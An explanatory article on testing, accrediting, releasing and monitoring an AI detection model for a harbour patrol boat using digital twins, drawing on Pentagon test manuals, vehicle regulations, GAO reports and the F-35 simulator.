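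Mixing synthetic and real images in a test set can hide poor performance on the real ones. If an independent test set has 800 synthetic images and 200 real ones, and the model finds the craft in 98% of the synthetic images and 70% of the real ones, its overall score is 92.4%. The model would pass the port authority's requirement of 85%, although it falls 15 percentage points short on real images.

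The manual requires test plans to identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and to explain how the training data relate to the test data. Simulations that complement live data must also go through the accreditation process. But the manual sets no minimum share of real data, and it doesn't require testers to use a different simulator from the developers. The port authority would be wise to set a minimum, require a different simulator, and score the model separately on real images. It should base its decision to field the model mainly on the real-image score, and use the synthetic score to look for failures in conditions for which it has no real footage.

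The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It would cover the patrol boat's detection model, but not the agents that learned to dogfight by trial and error or the language model that handles berth bookings. A simulator used in operational tests of the excluded systems would still need accreditation, because Manual 5000.102 has no such exclusion. Testers lack official procedures for the AI itself, which the department intends to add when the methods are more mature.

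As of July 2026, the Department of Defense's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of its rules, still gave 9 December 2024 as the date of both manuals and recorded no changes. But they may change soon. In March 2026, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), announced that the office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals. The report also calls for rigorous and continuous accreditation of simulations, so the accreditation requirement seems likely to survive the overhaul.

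### Automated vehicles and the F-35

Carmakers face similar requirements when seeking approval for automated vehicles. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 allows manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to submit simulated tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible. They have to explain what the tools can do, how closely the results match measurements, and how sound the data and algorithms are. They must also show that their staff can use the tools properly and that the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

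United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers a narrower function, automated lane keeping. It allows simulation especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a public road. The manufacturer must show that the simulation tool is valid for the situation and that its results correlate with physical tests. Both sets of rules therefore treat simulation as an addition to physical testing. Unlike the American manual, they require the manufacturer to assemble the evidence for its own simulator, and an approval authority then assesses that evidence.

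The European regulation originally covered only vehicles built in small series, and the Commission was preparing to extend it. The UN forum for vehicle rules had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving. A manufacturer therefore has to check which text applies on the date of its application.

The F-35 fighter shows how long it can take to build a simulator that testers will accept. Test ranges couldn't provide enough modern air defences and enemy aircraft for some of its operational test missions, so pilots had to fly them in a simulator. In 2015 the programme abandoned the manufacturer's simulator for a government one, the Joint Simulation Environment. Operational test flights began in December 2018, but pilots didn't complete the 64 official simulated missions until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years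 later than planned.

Hundreds of F-35s were already in service by then, because the Pentagon had kept buying them at lower production rates. The slow work on the simulator meant that crews flew the aircraft for years before testers had the full results. The port authority could avoid a similar delay with the patrol boat by starting to validate the twin when it orders the new camera, rather than when the model is ready.

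### Speed and independent testing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in June 2025 that 79 major American weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made speed the main aim of a reform of weapons buying. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", he said in November 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). While soldiers wait for a better weapon, they have to fight with the old one, and a model trained on last year's enemy signals may be useless by the time it passes every test.

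The same argument applies to the patrol boat. Suppose the old detection model finds only 30% of craft with the new thermal camera, and the retrained one would find at least 70%. If the boat meets 100 craft a month, a six-month delay means missing at least 240 more craft. Fielding the new model at once would clearly be better if the 70% figure is right, but the authority needs a trustworthy test to know whether it is.

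Independent testers are useful because developers are inclined to believe their own results. They want the project to succeed, and they may have trained and tested the model in the same flawed twin. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

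Better use of twins could in principle make testing faster and more thorough, but few programmes seem ready for it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) examined eight weapon programmes. None of the acquisition strategies and test plans it reviewed considered using digital twins to support repeated rounds of testing and improvement. GAO criticised the programmes for not planning to give testers twins, but didn't assess whether any existing twins were accurate.

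One reason is that testers often join a programme too late to influence the contract. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes said they hadn't asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. A port authority could have the same trouble if it bought the thermal camera without the manufacturer's measurements of its noise and distortion.

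GAO made 13 recommendations, including that military policy require involving testers early and using digital twins. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the congressional letter of August 2026, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

The independent test office has shrunk since Hegseth ordered a reorganisation in May 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that he expected it to save $300 million a year and described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law. The reorganisation cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) reports that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes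 dropped had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they didn't know well. These fields included electronic warfare, where AI may need frequent retraining. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They think these problems make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO found a risk but no confirmed case, according to Military Times. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that a separate Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

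Outsiders can check less of this work than before. According to the congressional letter, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon says the cuts to the office save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

The evidence for speeding up tests is stronger than that for cutting testers. GAO's December report attributes delays to slow, step-by-step development and to testers' late involvement, and having fewer testers will make it harder to involve them early in more programmes. Some testing could still be shorter. A team that retrains a model every month can keep one digital twin accredited for a stated range of conditions and run each new version through it within days, since it can't repeat five years of simulator work each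 time.

### The weakest kind of evidence

After accreditation, the manager still has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one decision. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a framework for this. It defines a sandbox as any controlled test environment with clear boundaries that records evidence about an AI system, including simulators, digital twins and supervised real-world trials. Under the framework, sandbox results support a claim about the fielded system only if they pass six filters. The table uses invented evidence to apply these filters to the claim that the patrol boat's model is fit for use in rain.

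| Filter | Evidence for the patrol boat | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | The engineers checked the simulated heat loss with a heated panel in real rain | Moderate |
| Coverage | 30,000 simulated patrols included every kind of rain in the harbour | Strong |
| Observability | The twin recorded every craft and every miss | Strong |
| Containment | The model under test could not affect a boat in service | Strong |
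| Transfer | The crew ran all its paired trials in dry weather | None |
| Governance | Independent testers kept the test set and signed the records | Strong |

Under the framework's weakest-link rule, the lowest rating limits the claim, so four strong ratings don't make up for the lack of evidence that results in simulated rain carry over to real rain. Another million simulated patrols would improve only the coverage, which is already strong. The authority can either run trials in real rain or limit its claim to dry weather, for which the paired trials provide evidence.

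The weakest link sets only an upper limit on confidence. If each of the six filters independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the weakest link is rated at 90%, but the chance that all six are sound is only 53%. The result of the weakest-link rule also depends on who rates the evidence. A developer might rate the panel test "strong" and an independent tester might rate it "weak", so they would reach different conclusions from the same data.

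The framework also covers attacks on the test. An intruder could use the connection that carries live data from a boat to the twin. Someone who altered the calibration data could make the twin's tests too easy, and a poor model would then pass without anyone touching the model. The engineers should therefore protect the twin's data and test records as carefully as the boat's software.

### A limited release

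The crew could field the new model in stages, starting with "shadow mode", in which it processes the real camera's images but the officer at the helm doesn't see its marks. The engineers compare the marks with what a lookout and the boat's radar found. This exposes the model to real spray, glare and engine vibration without anyone relying on it. Shadow mode doesn't show how the officer will react to the marks, for example whether frequent false alarms will lead the officer to ignore the screen.

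Next, one boat could use the model in dry weather with a lookout still on deck. If that goes well, the authority could add more boats and then harder conditions. DOT&E also wants to use data from early operational use of first versions, so limited releases could contribute to official assessments.

The authority should decide beforehand what result will stop the release. Suppose the model must find 85% of craft. The authority could check the first 40 independent encounters and withdraw the model if it misses 11 or more.

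| Craft the model really finds | Chance that the rule withdraws it |
| --- | --- |
| 85% | 3% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 65% | 88% |

The rule will probably catch a very bad model and will rarely withdraw one that just meets the requirement. But it would more often than not let through a model that finds only 75% of craft. A limited release of this size helps detect large errors in the twin, but the authority needs longer monitoring to detect moderate ones.

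### Monitoring and retesting

The Department of Defense's AI manual requires programmes to plan for monitoring before they field a system. In the plan, they must identify changes in the design or the surroundings that may call for more testing, and testers must make sure someone can detect changes in the incoming data in time. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page of answers about the test rules, advises programmes to re-evaluate a system if its environment, threats or targets change significantly.

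For the patrol boat, the engineers can track the average contrast of the images, the number of marks per hour and the model's confidence. These figures are easy to collect but don't show how many craft the model misses. If the camera slowly loses sensitivity, the number of marks per hour may fall, just as it would in a quiet week. Checking the marks isn't enough either. If the model marks 80 of 100 kayaks and the engineers review only those 80, they won't find the 20 it missed.

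They need a source of information that doesn't depend on the model. They could compare its marks with radar, or have someone watch a random 2% of the night footage, including hours without any marks. Radar may also miss an inflatable, so it is best to do both.

A written list of triggers keeps the crew from having to argue about every change. It might look like this.

| Trigger | Check on the twin | Check on the model |
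| --- | --- | --- |
| New camera software | Compare new simulated and real images | Repeat all regression tests |
| People start using electric surfboards | Add surfboards and measure their heat | Test surfboards and all older types of craft |
| Smugglers cover engines with wet canvas | Measure the canvas with the thermal camera | Test the disguise on the water |
| Two missed craft straight ahead in a month | Recreate both encounters | Limit its use until engineers find the cause |
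| Retraining for any reason | Confirm that its accreditation covers the new use | Repeat the tests with the withheld data |

Some changes need more than a new test. For example, if the smugglers' disguise works, the engineers have to generate data and retrain the model again. The list should also include software updates that seem unrelated to the AI, because they can change the images the model receives.

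### Returning to an earlier version

The manual calls for testers to support monitoring and control of a fielded system, such as automatic alerts, ways to switch it off, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. These controls make faster releases less risky because the crew can undo a bad update in minutes instead of waiting for a repair.

An earlier version is safe to restore only if it still suits the equipment. The patrol boat's previous detection model was trained on images from a daylight camera. If the new model fails and the crew restores the old one, the old model will have to process thermal images, which it never trained on, and may do even worse. Until a second thermal version has passed its tests, the safe fallback is to switch off the marks and put a lookout on deck.

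For each version, the engineers should save the model together with the code that prepares its images, the alarm threshold and the camera settings. They also need to practise restoring an earlier version. A rollback that requires a specialist with a laptop won't help a crew that discovers a problem at night.

Rolling back to an earlier version can't undo harm that has already happened, and it works only if someone notices the failure. It protects well against many false alarms, which the officer will notice at once, but poorly against missed kayaks. The authority should therefore demand stronger evidence about misses before the release.

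### Putting field data back into the twin

Patrols with the new model will produce thermal footage of many craft in many kinds of weather, which the engineers lacked at the start. The engineers could use this footage to calibrate the twin, retrain the model, or test either one, but each use needs separate recordings.

The simplest solution is to divide the footage before anyone looks at the results. For example, the engineers could draw lots to assign 60% of patrols to retraining and 20% to calibration. The independent testers would keep the remaining 20% and never show it to the developers. The engineers should assign whole evenings instead of single images. Two frames taken a second apart are almost identical, so the test would be too easy if one were used for training and the other for testing.

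The testers' share will gradually provide the real images of fog and rain that the first independent test set lacked, so the testers can then use fewer synthetic ones. The Department of Defense's simulation manual describes a similar cycle, in which engineers use the simulation to predict the result of a live test, run the test and use the difference to refine the simulation. If the engineers record each prediction before the patrol, they also build up a history of how wrong the twin usually is.

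The field data will also have gaps. If the authority allows the model only in dry weather, most of the new footage will show dry weather, and the twin will improve in the conditions it already simulates best. The crew can correct this by recording in rain with the marks switched off. Resynchronising the twin with such footage changes the simulation that the testers accredited, so they have to check the new version before it can support the next release.
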